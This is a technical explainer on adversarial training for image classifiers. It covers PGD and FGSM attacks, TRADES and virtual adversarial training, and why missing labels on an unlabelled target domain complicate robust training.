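# Supervised adversarial training: why it needs labels, and what breaks on unlabelled target domains

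## How adversarial training with PGD works

Adversarial training trains a classifier, usually a neural network that sorts images into categories, so that small malicious changes to its inputs do not change its answers. Ordinary training leaves networks very vulnerable to such changes. On RobustBench, a public leaderboard for defended image classifiers, a conventionally trained network correctly labels 94.78% of the test images in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour pictures in ten classes, such as cats, ships and trucks. When an attacker changes each pixel by at most about 3% of its range, the same network's accuracy falls to 0.0%, although the altered pictures mostly look the same to a person.

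Random noise of that size would do little harm. An adversarial attack does damage because it changes every pixel in the direction that increases the network's error, and anyone with access to the network can compute those directions. Adversarial training uses the same computation to generate training data. Throughout training, it repeatedly attacks the current network and trains it to give the correct answers on the altered images. The standard version needs the correct label for every training image, so it is a supervised method, which is a problem where labels are missing.

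### The objective

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave the method the mathematical form that most later work has kept. They wrote it as a minimisation with a maximisation inside it:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \mathcal{D}}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\right]$$

Here x is an image, written as a list of pixel values, y is its correct label, and θ is the network's weights. The pair (x, y) comes from a distribution 𝒟, and 𝔼 is the average over that distribution. In practice, training averages over a finite training set instead. The perturbation δ is a list of the same length as x, which the attacker adds to the image value by value. The norm ‖δ‖∞ is the largest absolute entry in δ, so the constraint lets the attacker change every value, but none by more than the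 perturbation budget ε. Computers usually store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so budgets are often written as fractions of 255. The usual choice for CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255, allows each value to shift by up to eight levels.

L is the loss, normally cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the network assigns to y. The loss is about 0.1 when the network gives the right class a probability of 0.9, and about 4.6 when the probability is 0.01.

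The inner attack holds the weights fixed and searches for the perturbation that raises the loss most on one image. The outer step then adjusts the weights to lower the average of these worst-case losses. A low value of the formula would be a strong guarantee, because if even the largest loss within the budget is small, no perturbation within the budget can make the network misclassify the image. The guarantee would cover only the permitted changes, not a rotated image or a larger shift in pixel values. It is also limited because nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a deep network, since the loss has many local maxima as δ varies.

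### One training iteration

Projected gradient descent, or PGD, is the usual way of approximating the inner maximum. (The name comes from minimisation; here the steps go up the loss, or equivalently down its negative.) Training works through the data in batches, and for each image in a batch PGD begins by adding a random perturbation from within the budget. It then applies this update several times:

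$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\left(\nabla_{x} L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\right)\right)$$

The gradient ∇ₓL has one number per pixel value, which measures how fast the loss would rise if that value increased. Backpropagation, which normally computes gradients for the weights, computes this one by continuing back to the input. The function sgn keeps only the sign of each number, so every pixel value moves up or down by the same amount α. Under this kind of budget, the attacker gains nothing by moving some pixels less than others. Finally, the projection Π moves any value that is more than ε from its original back to the edge of the permitted range.

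For example, a pixel with an original value of 120 and a budget of eight levels can range from 112 to 128. Each step moves it by two levels. If the random start puts the pixel at 125 and the gradient is positive for the next two steps, the pixel moves to 127 and then to 129, which the projection cuts back to 128. If the gradient later turns negative, the pixel moves to 126.

On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used seven PGD steps of size 2/255 during training. After the last step, the network classifies the perturbed image, the loss compares the prediction with the true label y, and an ordinary gradient step updates the weights. The procedure then discards the perturbed images because the updated network is vulnerable to somewhat different perturbations. It uses the label twice, first in the gradient that shapes the perturbation and then in the loss that updates the weights.

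Adversarial training with PGD takes more computing time than regular training because every attack step needs its own forward and backward pass through the network. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, put the computing time for an iteration with a ten-step attack at nine times that of a regular one.

Mądry and colleagues tested whether PGD finds perturbations close to the worst case by restarting it from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The searches ended at peaks that were far apart but had nearly the same loss, with no extreme outliers. From this they conjectured that no other attack relying only on gradients would do much better, and that a network trained to withstand PGD would therefore withstand those attacks too. The experiment cannot rule out an isolated, much higher peak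 that gradient methods seldom reach.

### Why the gradient at the perturbation is enough

The outer step hides a difficulty. The quantity to reduce is the worst-case loss,

$$\phi(\theta) = \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y),$$

and any change in the weights also changes which perturbation is worst. A correct gradient of φ might therefore seem to require differentiating through the whole attack. In practice the procedure treats the perturbation as a constant and differentiates only the loss at that point.

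The justification is Danskin's theorem, a result in optimisation from 1967. If the loss is smooth in the weights and a single perturbation δ* attains the maximum, then

$$\nabla\phi(\theta) = \nabla_\theta L(\theta, x+\delta^{*}, y).$$

This is because δ* already maximizes the loss. A small change in the weights may shift the best perturbation slightly, but near a maximum this shift adds almost nothing to the loss, so we can ignore it to first order.

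Real networks do not meet these conditions. Their most common building block, the ReLU, is not differentiable at zero, though Mądry and colleagues considered this harmless because training almost never hits that point exactly. More seriously, PGD returns a good perturbation rather than the best one. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) acknowledges that the theorem therefore does not strictly apply, but notes that the training works anyway.

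*Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) describes a case in which an imperfect inner attack stalls training because the gradient at the suboptimal perturbation it finds is zero. However, *On the Convergence and Robustness of Adversarial Training* (2021) proves that training still converges when a measurable criterion certifies that each perturbation is approximately the worst.

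Even with a perfect attack, a training step can raise the worst-case loss. Mądry and colleagues had concluded from the theorem that a step against the gradient at any worst-case perturbation lowers this loss, but *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* (Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues, 2023) gave a counterexample. The conclusion can fail when several perturbations tie for worst. Suppose a model has two weights, u and v, and the attacker has two options, which produce losses of u + 2v and u − 2v. At v = 0 they tie. If the attack returns the first option, the gradient is (1, 2), and a step of size η against it lowers u by η and takes v to −2η. The first loss falls by 5η, but the second rises by 3η and becomes the worst case, however small η is. Lowering u alone would have reduced both losses.

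Latorre and colleagues proposed a corrected direction that accounts for such ties, and on CIFAR-10 it raised robustness faster early in training. But plain PGD performed better on networks with ReLUs and batch normalisation (a common layer that rescales activations), and they had no theoretical explanation for this. The standard procedure is therefore supported more by experimental results than by the theorem.

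### The one-step attack

An older and cheaper attack, the fast gradient sign method or FGSM, spends the entire budget in a single step:

$$x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sgn}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\right)$$

FGSM is equivalent to PGD with one step of size ε and no random start. It would find the exact maximum of the loss if the loss were linear across the permitted range. The loss is often close to linear for small budgets, but not at ε = 8/255, and Mądry and colleagues' results on the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images show how much the nonlinearity matters. All the rows are for the same wide residual network, attacked with ε = 8/255.

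| Training images | Clean accuracy | Under FGSM | Under 7-step PGD | Under 20-step PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 95.2% | 32.7% | 4.1% | 3.5% |
| FGSM examples | 90.3% | 95.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| PGD examples | 87.3% | 56.1% | 50.0% | 45.8% |

The network trained on FGSM examples (middle row) does better on FGSM-attacked images than on clean ones, but it has no resistance to PGD. FGSM produces a very restricted set of perturbations, and the network learned to handle that set instead of becoming stable around each image. The researchers call this label leaking. Anyone who tested this network with FGSM alone would have reported a near-perfect defence.

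Training on PGD examples gave partial protection and lowered clean accuracy by about eight points. Smaller networks did worse. A version of the network one tenth as wide reached 79.4% on clean images and 43.7% under 20-step PGD. On MNIST, a simpler dataset of handwritten digits, the smallest networks failed to learn under PGD training and predicted the same class for every image. Mądry and colleagues called the CIFAR-10 robustness "still far from satisfactory".

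### Where supervised adversarial training stands

The current standard test on CIFAR-10 is AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks, at the same budget of 8/255. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) lists them. Two are refined versions of PGD. One maximises cross-entropy, and the other pushes images towards chosen wrong classes, using a loss built from differences between the network's raw scores. FAB searches for a small perturbation that moves the image across a decision boundary. Square Attack uses no gradients and only queries the network. An image counts towards robust accuracy only if all four attacks fail on it. The leaderboard's entry for the 2017 method has 44.04% robust accuracy on this test and 87.14% clean accuracy.

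In April 2026 the top entry on RobustBench was a 2024 model by Bartoldson and colleagues, with 93.68% clean accuracy and 73.71% under AutoAttack. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (June 2026) still lists it first. The training recipe is similar to earlier ones, with ten PGD steps of size 2/255 per image and a loss called TRADES that balances clean against robust accuracy. But the network is far larger, and its training data included 300 million synthetic images from generative models, compared with the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10 itself. The run took more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations.

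Any measured robust accuracy, including one from AutoAttack, is an upper bound, because a better attack could lower it. MeanSparse, which modifies the activations of the leading model after training, scores 75.28% under AutoAttack, but an attack designed around the modification reduced that to 73.10%. RobustBench therefore ranks it second.

Bartoldson and colleagues also trained many models of different sizes on different amounts of data to estimate how much further scale could improve robust accuracy. Their fitted curves level off near 90%, even with unlimited data of perfect quality. The benchmark seems to explain part of this limit. Three members of the team looked at the 2,629 attacked images that their best model had misclassified, and they misclassified many of them too. Assuming people would get all the remaining images right, average human accuracy is 90.46%. The team judged 727 of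 the images invalid because they no longer showed anything clear or had come to look like another class. Three people are a small sample, but their result is close to the limit of the fitted curves. The team estimates that reaching human accuracy by scale alone would take roughly 10³⁰ operations, about a billion times as many as the record model took.

Adversarial training still lowers clean accuracy, but by less than it used to. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared the 98 robust CIFAR-10 models on the leaderboard with ordinary ones. The robust models averaged 87.49% on clean images and 53.44% under AutoAttack. Their clean accuracy was on average 7.59 points below that of ordinary networks with the same or a closely related architecture, and 12.01 points below that of the best ordinary model of any kind. For the ten most robust models, the second gap narrows to 5.85 points. With every label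 available, the best supervised training protects about three quarters of the test images against a perturbation of eight levels, and it takes a lot of computation.

### When the target images have no labels

All of these results assume that the training images are labelled and come from the same distribution as the test images. Often neither is true. A company may have plenty of labelled images of one kind but need a classifier for another kind, which nobody has labelled. Unsupervised domain adaptation (UDA) is the study of this problem. The learner receives labelled images from a source domain and unlabelled images from a target domain, with the same classes in both, and must produce a classifier that works on the target.

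VisDA-2017 is a demanding and frequently used benchmark. Its source domain is computer renderings of 3D models, and its target domain is real photographs from COCO, a large public image collection. *A Survey of Unsupervised Domain Adaptation for Visual Recognition* (2021) reports 152,397 renderings and 55,388 photographs in twelve classes, including plane, car, horse, knife and person. The renderings need no manual labelling because the class of each 3D model is already known. According to *VisDA* (2017), the paper that introduced the dataset, there are 12,800 renderings of cars, made from 160 models, and 10,401 photographs of cars. There are 14,240 renderings of knives but only 2,075 photographs, so the domains differ in their mix of classes as well as in appearance.

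Researchers also use two smaller datasets. Office-31 has 31 classes of office objects in three domains: 2,817 images from Amazon, 795 from a webcam and 498 from a digital SLR camera. Using each domain as the source and each of the others as the target gives six tasks. Office-Home has about 15,500 images in four domains (artistic images, clip art, product photographs and everyday photographs), which gives twelve tasks.

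The best-known adaptation method is the domain-adversarial neural network (DANN), introduced by Yaroslav Ganin and Victor Lempitsky in *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation* (2014). It has three parts. A feature extractor turns an image into a list of numbers, a label predictor assigns a class from those numbers, and a domain discriminator predicts from the same numbers whether the image came from the source or the target. The label predictor learns from source images only, but the discriminator can learn from both domains because the dataset each image came from is known. A gradient reversal layer between the extractor and the discriminator passes features forwards unchanged but multiplies the gradient by −λ on the way back, where λ is a positive constant. The same update that makes the discriminator better at separating the domains therefore pushes the extractor to make them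 harder to separate. According to *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (2015), the features become useful for classification and similar across domains, so the label predictor can then work on target images.

The word "adversarial" in DANN refers to this contest between extractor and discriminator. DANN does not train on perturbed images and gives no protection against them. Awais, Zhou and colleagues measured its accuracy with and without such perturbations in *Adversarial Robustness for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*. On VisDA-2017, DANN raised accuracy on the real photographs from 43.05%, for a network trained on the renderings alone, to 71.34%. It also raised accuracy from 77.80% to 85.79% on Office-31 and from 58.29% to 63.39% on Office-Home. Under 20-step PGD with ε = 3/255, a much smaller budget than is usual on CIFAR-10, the adapted networks scored 0% on VisDA-2017 and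 Office-31 and 0.05% on Office-Home.

We cannot apply the min-max objective to the target images because it requires the label y, which they lack. We can train on the labelled source images alone, but the resulting robustness transfers poorly to the target.

### Who holds the labels at test time

Robust accuracy on a target domain is still well defined, because the benchmark datasets contain target labels, which researchers withhold during training and use for testing. Awais and colleagues define robustness as accuracy on the target images after an attack within the budget. Lo and Patel (2022), in *Exploring Adversarially Robust Training for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, explicitly assume that the attacker has the target labels, which the trainer lacks. Their main tests are also white-box, meaning that the attacker knows the network's weights and can compute its gradients.

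Knowing the true label gives the attacker little advantage. If the network classifies a clean image correctly, an attacker with full access can read the label from its output. If the network misclassifies the clean image, the attacker could leave it unchanged and it would still count as an error. The trainer cannot use the network's predictions in place of labels, because training has to correct the network's mistakes on target images.

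The convention matters in practice because someone with a truly unlabelled target domain cannot compute clean or robust accuracy on it. They cannot check whether a defence that did well on VisDA-2017 works on their own images without labelling at least a sample of them.

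## Where the label enters, and what can replace it

Adversarial training uses the label in both of its steps. In the inner attack, the label determines which way PGD moves each pixel. In the outer step, it is the answer the network is trained to give on the perturbed image. Nobody checks that the label is still correct for that image. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014), which introduced FGSM, describes the training procedure as copying labels from nearby points. An unlabelled image has no label to copy, so both steps need a substitute, usually one that a network computes from the image.

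### The label in the gradient

The last layer of a classifier gives each class k a raw score z_k, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

For an image whose true class is y, the cross-entropy loss is therefore

$$L = -\log p_y = -z_y + \log \sum_j e^{z_j}.$$

The attack needs the gradient of this loss with respect to the image x. The first term contributes −∇ₓz_y. By the chain rule, the second contributes the gradient of every logit, weighted by that class's probability. Together they give

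$$\nabla_x L = \sum_k p_k \nabla_x z_k - \nabla_x z_y = \sum_k \left(p_k - \mathbf{1}[k=y]\right)\nabla_x z_k,$$

where **1**[k = y] is 1 for the true class and 0 for the others. Anyone with the network can compute the weighted sum for an unlabelled photograph. The label matters only for the term −∇ₓz_y.

Suppose the network gives an image probabilities of 0.7 for cat, 0.2 for dog and 0.1 for ship. If the correct label is cat, the three coefficients are −0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, so the attack lowers the cat logit and raises the other two, dog more than ship. If the correct label for the same image is dog, the same network gives coefficients of 0.7, −0.8 and 0.1, so the attack raises the cat logit instead.

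All the coefficients approach zero as p_y approaches 1, which can stop an attack from working. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, the paper that introduced AutoAttack, Croce and Hein (2020) found a CIFAR-10 defence for which rounding turned almost every gradient entry into exactly zero, so a hundred PGD steps achieved little. Dividing all the logits by a constant, which leaves the network's decisions unchanged, made the same attack much more effective. An attack on the network's own predicted class is especially prone to this problem because that class has the highest probability by definition.

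The outer step uses the same coefficients, calculated on the perturbed image and multiplied by the gradients of the logits with respect to the weights. Any list of target probabilities q_k can therefore replace the label. Replacing **1**[k = y] with q_k gives a gradient of Σ(p_k − q_k)∇z_k for both steps.

### What a wrong label does

For example, suppose a model classifies inputs with two coordinates as +1 or −1 using the score s = 2x₁ − x₂. It predicts +1 if the score is positive, and its loss is log(1 + e^(−ys)), where y is the true class. The input (0.5, 0.2) has a score of 0.8, so the model predicts +1. If the true class is −1, the loss is log(1 + e^0.8) ≈ 1.171.

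The attacker may change each coordinate by at most 0.1. Since the score is linear, the attacker does best by moving both coordinates the full distance, which changes the score by 0.1 × (2 + 1) = 0.3. Goodfellow and colleagues noted that FGSM is exact for models of this kind. With the true label, the attack moves the input to (0.6, 0.1), which raises the score to 1.1 and the loss to 1.387.

Without the true label, we might use the model's prediction, +1, as a pseudo-label. The attack then lowers the score to make +1 less likely, moving the input to (0.4, 0.3) and the score to 0.5. The loss measured with the pseudo-label rises from 0.371 to 0.474, but the true loss falls from 1.171 to 0.974. The attack has therefore found the input with the lowest true loss within the budget, instead of the highest.

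The mistake is easy to make even in a written derivation. Goodfellow and colleagues published a closed formula for the worst-case loss of such a model, but the formula is correct only for class +1. For this example, it gives 0.974 instead of 1.387.

The outer step then trains the model to predict +1 on the perturbed input, which raises the score and reinforces the error. We can separate the effects of the two uses of the label by combining either label in the attack with either label in the outer step. The last column gives the score of the original input after one gradient step of size 1 on the weights. This score starts at 0.8 and should fall below zero.

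| Label in the attack | Label in the outer step | Perturbed input | True loss there before the update | Original input's score after the update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 (true) | −1 (true) | (0.6, 0.1) | 1.387 | 0.560 |
| +1 (pseudo) | −1 (true) | (0.4, 0.3) | 0.974 | 0.638 |
| −1 (true) | +1 (pseudo) | (0.6, 0.1) | 1.387 | 0.880 |
| +1 (pseudo) | +1 (pseudo) | (0.4, 0.3) | 0.974 | 0.898 |

A wrong label in the attack alone makes the correction smaller (0.638 instead of 0.560), but a wrong label in the outer step reverses it. The label therefore matters more in the outer step, at least in this model. With more than two classes, a wrong pseudo-label does not usually reverse the attack exactly, but the outer step still trains the model towards the wrong answer. Wrong pseudo-labels are common on a new domain. DANN's, for example, would be wrong for more than a quarter of the VisDA-2017 photographs.

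### Pseudo-labels, soft predictions and features

The +1 in the example is a hard pseudo-label, which gives all the probability to one class. Zhang, Zhou and Zhang (2021), in *On the Robustness of Domain Adaption to Adversarial Attacks*, used such labels to attack adaptation models, including DANN, on target images. They considered it unrealistic to require true labels for a target domain, as existing attacks did. Any supervised procedure can use hard pseudo-labels unchanged, but they discard the network's uncertainty. The two-class model gives +1 a probability of only 0.69, which the pseudo-label replaces with 1.

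A soft prediction keeps all the probabilities. The attack then looks for the perturbation that changes them most, and the outer step reduces that change. The usual measure of change is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the clean prediction p to the perturbed prediction p′:

$$D(p \,\|\, p') = \sum_k p_k \log\frac{p_k}{p'_k}$$

It is zero when the two predictions are identical and positive otherwise. With the clean prediction held fixed, it differs from cross-entropy only by a constant, so its gradient has the form above with q_k = p_k(x), the clean probability of class k.

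In the two-class example, the divergence is 0.0092 if the score rises to 1.1 and 0.0100 if it falls to 0.5. The divergence is therefore slightly larger in the harmless direction, although a gradient search that starts on the other side will end at 1.1. The outer step does much less damage than it does with a hard pseudo-label, because the target is the original probability of 0.69 instead of 1. When the attack lowers the score to 0.5, a step of size 1 moves the score of the original input from 0.8 to 0.818, compared with 0.898 for the hard pseudo-label. But the step does not correct the mistake, because a consistency loss such as this one trains the network to give the same answer across the permitted range, whether or not the answer is right.

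The third substitute compares features, the numbers from which the last layer computes the logits. If F(x) is the list of features for an image x, the attack can maximise the squared distance between F(x + δ) and F(x), and the outer step can reduce it. This doesn't require class probabilities, so it works even before anyone has trained a classification layer for the task. But some changes in the features have no effect on the logits, and an attack can use up its budget on those.

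*Domain Adaptation with Adversarial Training on Penultimate Activations* (Sun, Lu and Ling, 2022) also works with these features, but perturbs them directly instead of perturbing the pixels. The attack looks for the change in the features that most alters the predicted probabilities, which is much easier to find because only the linear last layer lies between the features and the probabilities. On VisDA-2017, a 101-layer network trained on the renderings alone averaged 52.4% accuracy over the twelve classes of photographs. A consistency loss with perturbed pixels raised this to 71.9%, and perturbing the features raised it to 85.2%. However, these accuracies were measured on unperturbed photographs, and training against feature changes of a fixed size doesn't limit how far an attacker can move the features by changing pixels.

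### Why the KL attack cannot start from the clean image

At zero perturbation, the perturbed prediction equals the clean one, so every coefficient p_k(x + δ) − p_k(x) is zero and the gradient vanishes. The gradient must vanish there because the divergence is never negative and equals zero at that point, which is therefore a minimum. PGD started from the clean image would stay there, and FGSM would produce no perturbation. The same problem affects the squared distance between an image's features and their clean values. It does not normally affect a comparison with another network, whose prediction on the clean image usually differs somewhat.

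Virtual adversarial training (VAT) avoids the problem by using the curvature of the divergence, which is not zero at the minimum. Miyato, Maeda and colleagues (2015), in *Distributional Smoothing with Virtual Adversarial Training*, introduced the method, and their longer paper *Virtual Adversarial Training* (2017) explains it in detail. The word "virtual" refers to the labels, for which the network's current predictions stand in. For a small perturbation r,

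$$D(r) \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\, r^{\top} H r,$$

where H is the matrix of second derivatives of D at r = 0. VAT limits the Euclidean length of the perturbation to ε instead of limiting each pixel separately. Under this limit, the most damaging direction is the eigenvector of H with the largest eigenvalue.

H is too large to compute for every image. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 colour values, so its matrix would have more than nine million entries. VAT approximates the eigenvector by power iteration:

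1. Draw a random direction d of length 1.
2. Move the image a tiny distance ξ along d (Miyato and colleagues used ξ = 10⁻⁶) and compute the gradient of D there. Since the gradient at the starting point is zero, the result is approximately ξHd.
3. Rescale this gradient to length 1 and use it as the new d.
4. Repeat if necessary, then multiply d by ε.

Each multiplication by H stretches the part of d that lies along the dominant eigenvector more than the rest, so d turns towards that eigenvector. Miyato and colleagues found that iterations beyond the first brought no substantial improvement on their benchmarks. With one iteration, an update to the weights takes three backward passes.

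In the two-class example, H is p(1 − p)ww^⊤, where w = (2, −1) is the weight vector and p is the probability of +1. A single iteration therefore gives a vector exactly parallel to w, but the random start determines whether it points along w or −w. Because r^⊤Hr has the same value for r and −r, it can identify the line along which the prediction is most sensitive, but not which direction along that line increases the true loss, which a label would determine.

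Even so, finding the sensitive line improves accuracy considerably. Miyato and colleagues compared VAT with a version that skips the power iteration and perturbs each image in a random direction. With 100 labelled MNIST digits and the rest unlabelled, the random version misclassified 6.81% of clean test images and VAT 1.36%. With 4,000 labels on CIFAR-10, the error was 18.56% for the random version and 14.87% for VAT. Miyato and colleagues were trying to improve clean accuracy with few labels, and a single approximate step is a weak attack by the standards of adversarial training.

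### TRADES

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, solved the problem more simply when they introduced TRADES, the loss behind the leading CIFAR-10 model on RobustBench. They add a little Gaussian noise, with a standard deviation of 0.001 on pixel values between 0 and 1, and start PGD from there. The gradient is no longer zero, and repeated steps can carry the image to the edge of the budget. The objective is

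$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\left[L(f(x), y) + \frac{1}{\lambda}\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L\big(f(x), f(x+\delta)\big)\right],$$

where f(x) is the network's list of class probabilities and 1/λ sets the weight of the second term. The first term is the ordinary loss on the clean image, and it needs the true label. The second compares the clean prediction with the perturbed one, so neither the attack nor the penalty for a successful attack uses the label. Zhang and colleagues pointed out that unlabelled images could therefore contribute to it.

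Like TRADES, VAT combines a supervised loss on labelled images with a consistency loss on all images. One difference is that VAT treats the prediction on the clean image as a fixed target during the update, whereas TRADES also differentiates through it. The TRADES update can therefore reduce disagreement between the clean and perturbed predictions by changing either or both.

When every image has a label, removing the label from the attack does not seem to reduce robustness. On CIFAR-10 with ε = 0.031 (about 8/255), TRADES with a weight of 6 reached 84.92% clean accuracy and 56.61% under 20-step PGD. The model by Mądry and colleagues, trained with true labels in both steps, scored 87.30% and 47.04% in the same comparison. But training still has to search for a bad perturbation. An earlier method that instead penalised changes in the prediction under random Gaussian noise reached 94.64% on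 clean images but only 0.15% under PGD.

### When the attack gives the label away

Using true labels in the attack can even do harm, as the label leaking in Mądry and colleagues' FGSM-trained network suggests. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio had already found and named this effect on ImageNet in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016). After training on FGSM examples, their network correctly classified 76.6% of clean images but 88.7% of images that FGSM had perturbed by up to 8/255.

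The gradient formula suggests that this can happen because a one-step attack adds a pattern that depends on the label. In the two-class model above, FGSM always adds (0.1, −0.1) to inputs of class −1 and (−0.1, 0.1) to inputs of class +1. A more flexible network could learn to infer the class from such patterns. The test attack also uses the true label, so the same patterns appear in the test images. Kurakin and colleagues define a label as leaked if the network classifies an image correctly after an attack that used the true label but misclassifies it after an attack that did not.

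They found that leaking disappeared when the attack took several steps, presumably because its patterns are more varied, or when it did not use the true label. One attack of the second kind moves the image towards the class the network considers least likely. A network trained and tested with this attack scored, as expected, higher on clean images (77.3%) than on images attacked at 8/255 (73.4%).

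Other researchers questioned whether true labels are the whole cause. *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* (2017) reports label leaking even when the attack was not given true labels, and argues that the leaking is a natural result of training on one-step examples. Avoiding true labels may also weaken the attack. According to *Gray-box Adversarial Training* (2018), FGSM with the true label does more damage than versions aimed at the least likely class or a random class.

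The choice of label-free target also matters. Kurakin and colleagues recommended replacing the true label with the predicted class when testing networks, but doing so in training hardly helped. Under true-label FGSM at 2/255, a network trained on attacks against its predicted class scored 43.2%, compared with 40.7% for an ordinary network and 72.9% for one trained on attacks towards the least likely class. None of the three networks had trained on true-label FGSM, so label leaking should not have inflated their scores. However, all of these attacks are one-step, so the results give little evidence about resistance to PGD.

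### Robust error and the teacher's error

How far can training without target labels go? A short argument gives a limit. Call the network that we want to make robust the student, f, and let a second network, the teacher g, label the clean images. Here f(x) and g(x) stand for the predicted classes. Suppose the student misclassifies a perturbed image, so that f(x + δ) ≠ y. Then at least one of two things must be true: the student disagrees with the teacher, or the teacher is wrong about the clean image. If neither were true, f(x + δ) would equal g(x), which would equal y. Counting each error as 1, we get

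$$\mathbf{1}[f(x+\delta) \ne y] \;\le\; \mathbf{1}[f(x+\delta) \ne g(x)] + \mathbf{1}[g(x) \ne y].$$

Now take the worst perturbation for each image. The last term does not change, because the teacher sees only the clean image. Averaging over the images gives

$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\max_{\delta}\mathbf{1}[f(x+\delta) \ne y]}_{\text{student's robust error}} \;\le\; \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\max_{\delta}\mathbf{1}[f(x+\delta) \ne g(x)]}_{\text{disagreement under attack}} \;+\; \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\,\mathbf{1}[g(x) \ne y]}_{\text{teacher's clean error}}.$$

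If the teacher misclassifies 20% of the target images and an attacker can make the student disagree with the teacher on 30%, the student's robust error is at most 50%. We can estimate the disagreement from unlabelled images, though a real attack may miss some of it. Measuring the teacher's error requires target labels. The teacher doesn't have to be robust, since it never receives a perturbed image, but it has to be accurate on the target domain.

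The same reasoning gives a lower limit. If the teacher is wrong about an image and no perturbation makes the student disagree with it, the student is wrong too. The student's robust error therefore cannot be lower than the teacher's error minus the disagreement. In the example, this only shows that the error is at least 0%, which is always true. As the disagreement shrinks, though, both limits approach the teacher's 20%, and a student that matches its teacher under every attack has exactly the teacher's error. A student can do better than its teacher only by disagreeing on images that the teacher gets wrong. The upper limit counts these corrections as disagreement, so they raise it even though they lower the student's error.

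*TAROT* (Yang, Lee and Kim, 2025) uses this kind of disagreement to bound the robust error on a target domain. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) takes a simpler approach, applying the TRADES loss to unlabelled images with the predictions of a separate, conventionally trained network as the target.

The student can also be its own teacher. Setting g = f gives

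$$\text{robust error} \;\le\; \text{clean error} + \mathbb{E}\max_{\delta}\mathbf{1}[f(x+\delta) \ne f(x)],$$

and the last term is the consistency loss, here as a count of changed predictions. Uesato, Alayrac and colleagues (2019), in *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?*, train on unlabelled images with a smooth version of this term. Zhang and colleagues start from an exact version. Robust error equals clean error plus boundary error, which is the share of images that the network classifies correctly but that an attacker can push across a decision boundary. Boundary error depends on labels through the word "correctly". Dropping that condition removes the labels and turns the equation into an inequality, because the consistency loss also counts images that the network had already misclassified.

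The PGD-trained CIFAR-10 model by Mądry and colleagues has a clean error of 12.7 points and a boundary error, measured with 20-step PGD, of 41.5 points. Unlabelled images can help to reduce the boundary error, which makes up most of this model's robust error. That share can be smaller on a new domain, where the clean error is often much higher.

These inequalities apply to error counts, but training needs smooth losses such as cross-entropy and KL divergence, for which the simple argument does not hold. Zhang and colleagues proved a related bound for smooth losses in two-class problems. When they trained a network to tell ones from threes in MNIST, the two sides of their bound differed by less than 0.007.

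### Why consistency is not enough

A classifier that gives the same output for every image has a consistency loss of zero, because no perturbation can change its prediction. It would therefore be an optimal solution if training minimised the consistency loss alone. But on the CIFAR-10 test set, which has equal numbers of images in its ten classes, it would have 10% clean accuracy and 10% robust accuracy at any perturbation budget, which is no better than random guessing.

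In some problems, a constant classifier even has the lowest robust error. Zhang and colleagues give an example where inputs are numbers between 0 and 1, and the correct class alternates between consecutive intervals of width ε. The best ordinary classifier makes no errors on clean inputs, but an attacker who can shift each input by up to ε can move every one into a neighbouring interval, so the classifier's robust error is 100%. A classifier that always predicts "positive" is wrong half the time, with or without an attack. As the weight on consistency grows, the solution of the TRADES objective tends towards this constant classifier.

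Real datasets show a milder version of the same conflict. When Zhang and colleagues raised the weight 1/λ from 0.1 to 5 for a smaller network on CIFAR-10, robust accuracy under 20-step PGD rose from 26.53% to 50.64%, while clean accuracy fell from 91.31% to 81.72%. Even with labels, a network can collapse completely, as the smallest MNIST networks of Mądry and colleagues did.

Forbidding constant answers would not solve the problem. A classifier that sorts photographs by average brightness is also very consistent, because changing each pixel by at most eight levels moves the average by at most eight, so only photographs near the threshold can switch class. Swapping a good classifier's outputs for cat and dog also leaves the consistency loss unchanged, because the loss contains no information about which class is which.

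That information has to come from labels somewhere, but a few can be enough. Miyato and colleagues illustrated this with eight labelled and 1,000 unlabelled points in a plane. Early in training, the classifier's decision boundary ran through clusters of points, where small perturbations changed many predictions. VAT pushed the boundary out of the clusters, and the labelled points determined which class each cluster received. This relies on the classes forming separate clusters and on each cluster containing at least one correctly labelled point.

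A fixed teacher supplies label information indirectly. If it assigns equal numbers of images to each of ten classes, a student that predicts the same class for every image will differ from it on 90% of them, so this constant solution no longer gives a low loss. But the teacher must have learned its classes from labelled images, and in unsupervised domain adaptation all of those come from the source domain.

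## CIFAR-10 and SVHN with most labels removed

Substitutes for labels should work best when the unlabelled images come from the same distribution as the labelled ones. Researchers can create this situation by discarding most of the labels from a labelled dataset. They can also train on the full set of labels to measure how much robustness the missing labels would add. Several groups ran this experiment independently in 2019, prompted by a 2018 theoretical result that robust learning can need far more training examples than ordinary learning.

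### Why robust learning needs more data

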